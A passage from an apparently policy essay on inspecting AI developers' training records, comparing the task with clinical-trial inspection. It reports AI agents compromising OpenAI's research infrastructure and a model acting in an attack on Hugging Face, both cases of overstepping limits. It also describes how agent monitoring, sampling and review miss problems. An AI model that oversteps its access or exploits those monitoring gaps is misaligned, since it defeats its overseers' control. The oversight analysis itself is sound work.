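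When a model writes a change, a developer could record the model version, the session, the person whose request led to the change, and whoever approved it. These records would distinguish who did the work from who is responsible for it, as in a clinical trial, where nurses take the readings but the investigator remains responsible for them. If one agent starts another, the new agent's record should identify the agent that started it, so that an inspector can trace the instructions back to a person.

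Developers do not always have this information. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic put Claude's share of its merged code at more than 80% in May 2026 and acknowledged gaps in the system that attributes code to Claude. A name in the log is also of little use if that person did not understand the change. One employee quoted there described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

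Human reviewers may not be able to keep up with the volume of code. If an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, reviewing one engineer's work at 45 times the 2024 output would take 15 hours a day. Anthropic already described human review as a bottleneck when its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2024.

Anthropic has a Claude reviewer read every proposed code change. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. That is impressive, since skilled engineers had missed these bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them. If the author and the reviewer are both versions of Claude, they may also share blind spots. A developer could reduce this risk by using another company's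 model as a second reviewer, at least for code that contains no secrets.

Agents take even more actions than they make code changes. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Software screens each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000. Other software examines the transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further checks, of which about 50 reach a person, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures.

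People therefore read about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and software chooses which one. An inspector should draw a random sample from the rest. A sample of 299 would probably catch a problem affecting 1% of them, and Anthropic's reviewers receive about that many transcripts in six weeks.

A developer could still have people read the changes that matter most to an inspector, which are changes to the code that prepares graders' inputs, to the data filters and to the logging software. If these make up 1% of all changes, review would fall from 15 hours a day per engineer to nine minutes. The developer would have to prevent agents from altering this code without a named person's approval, which seems a modest restriction for the protection it gives.

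Research by agents may be easier to reconstruct than research by people in one respect, because sessions with agents are already written down, whereas conversations in a corridor are not. OpenAI noticed that its researchers were posting fewer questions in one of the main channels for technical help from colleagues, apparently because they now ask agents. The sessions also record human decisions. Over the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

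When AI agents do the research, an inspector could read the whole scoring rubric first, much as a clinical inspector starts with the protocol, and then sample the agents' sessions. In a study Anthropic published in April, people chose the problem and wrote the rubric, and Claude agents designed every experiment. The agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Weak supervision leaves some of the strong model's ability unused, and the agents recovered 97% of that lost performance, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power.

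Measuring how much of the research is automated also depends on AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, based on about 15,000 tasks drawn from work logs, messages and documents. Claude studied how staff and agents did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations monitor figures like these.

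Inspection would become much harder if nobody at the company understood how a model was built. Anthropic told investors that it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, and that it may change its safety policy to keep people in charge. It also warned that the data it uses to measure its pace arrive late, so it might not recognise a sharp acceleration until after it had happened.

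If a company went that far anyway, an inspector could still follow the hashes and replay segments of training, but would have no engineer to interview. To question an agent about a past decision, the inspector would need the transcript of its session and the model that produced it, so the developer would have to keep both. The agent might also invent a plausible reason, as people sometimes do.

Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors enforcing a slowdown could limit how long agents work alone and prevent agents from starting training runs. Reconstruction requires less, since an inspector mainly needs every job to have a signed manifest that traces back to a person's request. Developers would also strongly resist such limits. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to automate AI research and a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails.

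### Does inspection slow innovation?

Developers who claim that inspection slows innovation can find some evidence in medicine. When the European Commission proposed in 2012 to replace the EU's 2001 clinical trials law, it reported that applications to run trials had fallen by 25% between 2007 and 2011, that administrative costs for non-commercial sponsors had risen by 98% under the law, and that the average delay before a trial could begin had grown by 90%, to 152 days. The Commission did not blame the law alone for the fall in applications.

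Much of that burden came from getting permission to start, which is different from keeping records that inspectors can check later. Making developers wait 152 days before each large run would delay them by longer than the usual gap between major releases, while making them log the run would not delay it at all. People who object to inspection often have a waiting period in mind, and they are right that it would be burdensome.

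Doctors and academic researchers have also complained that good clinical practice added paperwork without improving the data, and the low yield of checking every value against the patient's file supports their complaint. *From Bench-to-Bedside* (2024), a review of how companies develop and test drugs, describes how regulators responded by moving from exhaustive checking to the proportionate approach that is now part of E6(R3).

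The RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments was simple and fast, though it still had a protocol, random assignment and a regulator. British hospitals began enrolling patients in March 2020, using short forms and relying on existing health service records for much of the follow-up. By mid-June the trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

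An AI developer can copy the proportionate approach more easily than a hospital can, because a scheduling system can write a manifest in a fraction of a second, while nurses have to fill in forms by hand. But lawyers and auditors may ask for signed forms as well. A developer with 10,000 jobs and a two-page form for each would produce 20,000 pages that nobody reads, and researchers would learn to copy the answers from the last form.

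The closest evidence from AI comes from OpenAI, which introduced new controls after its agents compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July 2026, it shut down the software service that ran its training environments, then restored it with more restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted.

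On 7 August OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure environments. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

This suggests that strict controls can slow work on one model while leaving a company's total activity almost unchanged. The evidence covers only one week at one company, and the replacement work may have been less valuable, since the researchers presumably had good reasons to prefer Astra. The controls were also security measures, which can stop a job from running, whereas a logging rule only records it. The shift between models matters to inspectors as much as the slowdown, because if record-keeping rules covered only a developer's newest model, some of the work would probably move to models outside the rules.

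Checking training records also takes staff time, but it should seldom delay a release. It would mostly be a systems audit, and Gomez and colleagues find that such audits are usually not on the critical path to deployment. An inspection in the week before a launch would still be disruptive, so the two sides could agree to avoid those weeks unless there is an urgent concern.

### Do good records help developers?

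Some defenders of inspection argue that its benefits to developers would make up for the burden, because developers need good records to find their own mistakes. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts supports this. Anthropic found that all four tests that had reached the internet came from the same outside partner, according to Stan. A company that had deleted the transcripts could have fixed the one test it heard about and missed the other three.

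After a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the cause, an obscure debugging option. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. If every job has a complete list of its settings, a person or an agent can compare the jobs that crashed with those that didn't.

AI also makes complete records more valuable. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. A developer could give an agent the archive of an old experiment and ask it to repeat the result. If the agent failed, the archive would probably be incomplete, and the developer would learn this before an inspector did.

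Outside scrutiny can help in the same way. When METR assessed Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring system and found several vulnerabilities unknown to Anthropic.

These examples show that records are useful, but they all come from cases that went well, and they do not show that developers would keep enough records voluntarily. A researcher fixing a crash needs the job's settings that week, while an inspector may need them three years later, with proof that nobody has changed them. A company also has little use for a record of who knew about a problem and when, and its lawyers may prefer that none exists. Developers will probably keep the records that help them debug, so an inspection law should concentrate on other requirements, such as keeping records for years, protecting them from editing and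 documenting the reasons for decisions.

### Where the comparison with clinical trials fails

Most training is exploratory, unlike a late-stage clinical trial, which is designed to answer a question the company chose in advance. Early experiments are more like the search for new drugs, in which chemists may try thousands of compounds with no protocol for each. The strict rules for clinical trials begin when a company tests a compound on people.

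AI developers could have a similar dividing line, with automatic logging for experiments and a written plan for the final run and the tests that support a release. But unlike a compound in a flask, a model can act outside the laboratory before it is released, as the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face did. The stricter rules would therefore have to start before release, perhaps when a model first gets access to tools, the company's systems or a large number of staff.

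Another difference is that a trial's records are the main evidence that the drug works, because nobody can find that out by examining the pill. Anyone with access to an AI model can test much of what it does directly, so training records matter mainly for what testing cannot reveal. A regulator should therefore not demand clinical standards of proof for every ordinary capability.

The most important difference is that a drug company needs approval to sell its product and most AI developers do not, although a company selling AI as a medical device may need the FDA's permission. Fines alone are a poor substitute for that requirement. *P-hacking in clinical trials* describes the FDA's efforts to enforce the reporting rules as very limited. Even if a regulator fined an AI developer the full $10,000 a day, a year of fines would come to $3.65 million. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the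 third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, and at that rate the company takes in $3.65 million in about half an hour. A developer would have a much stronger reason to keep good records if poor ones could delay a release or lose it a large customer.
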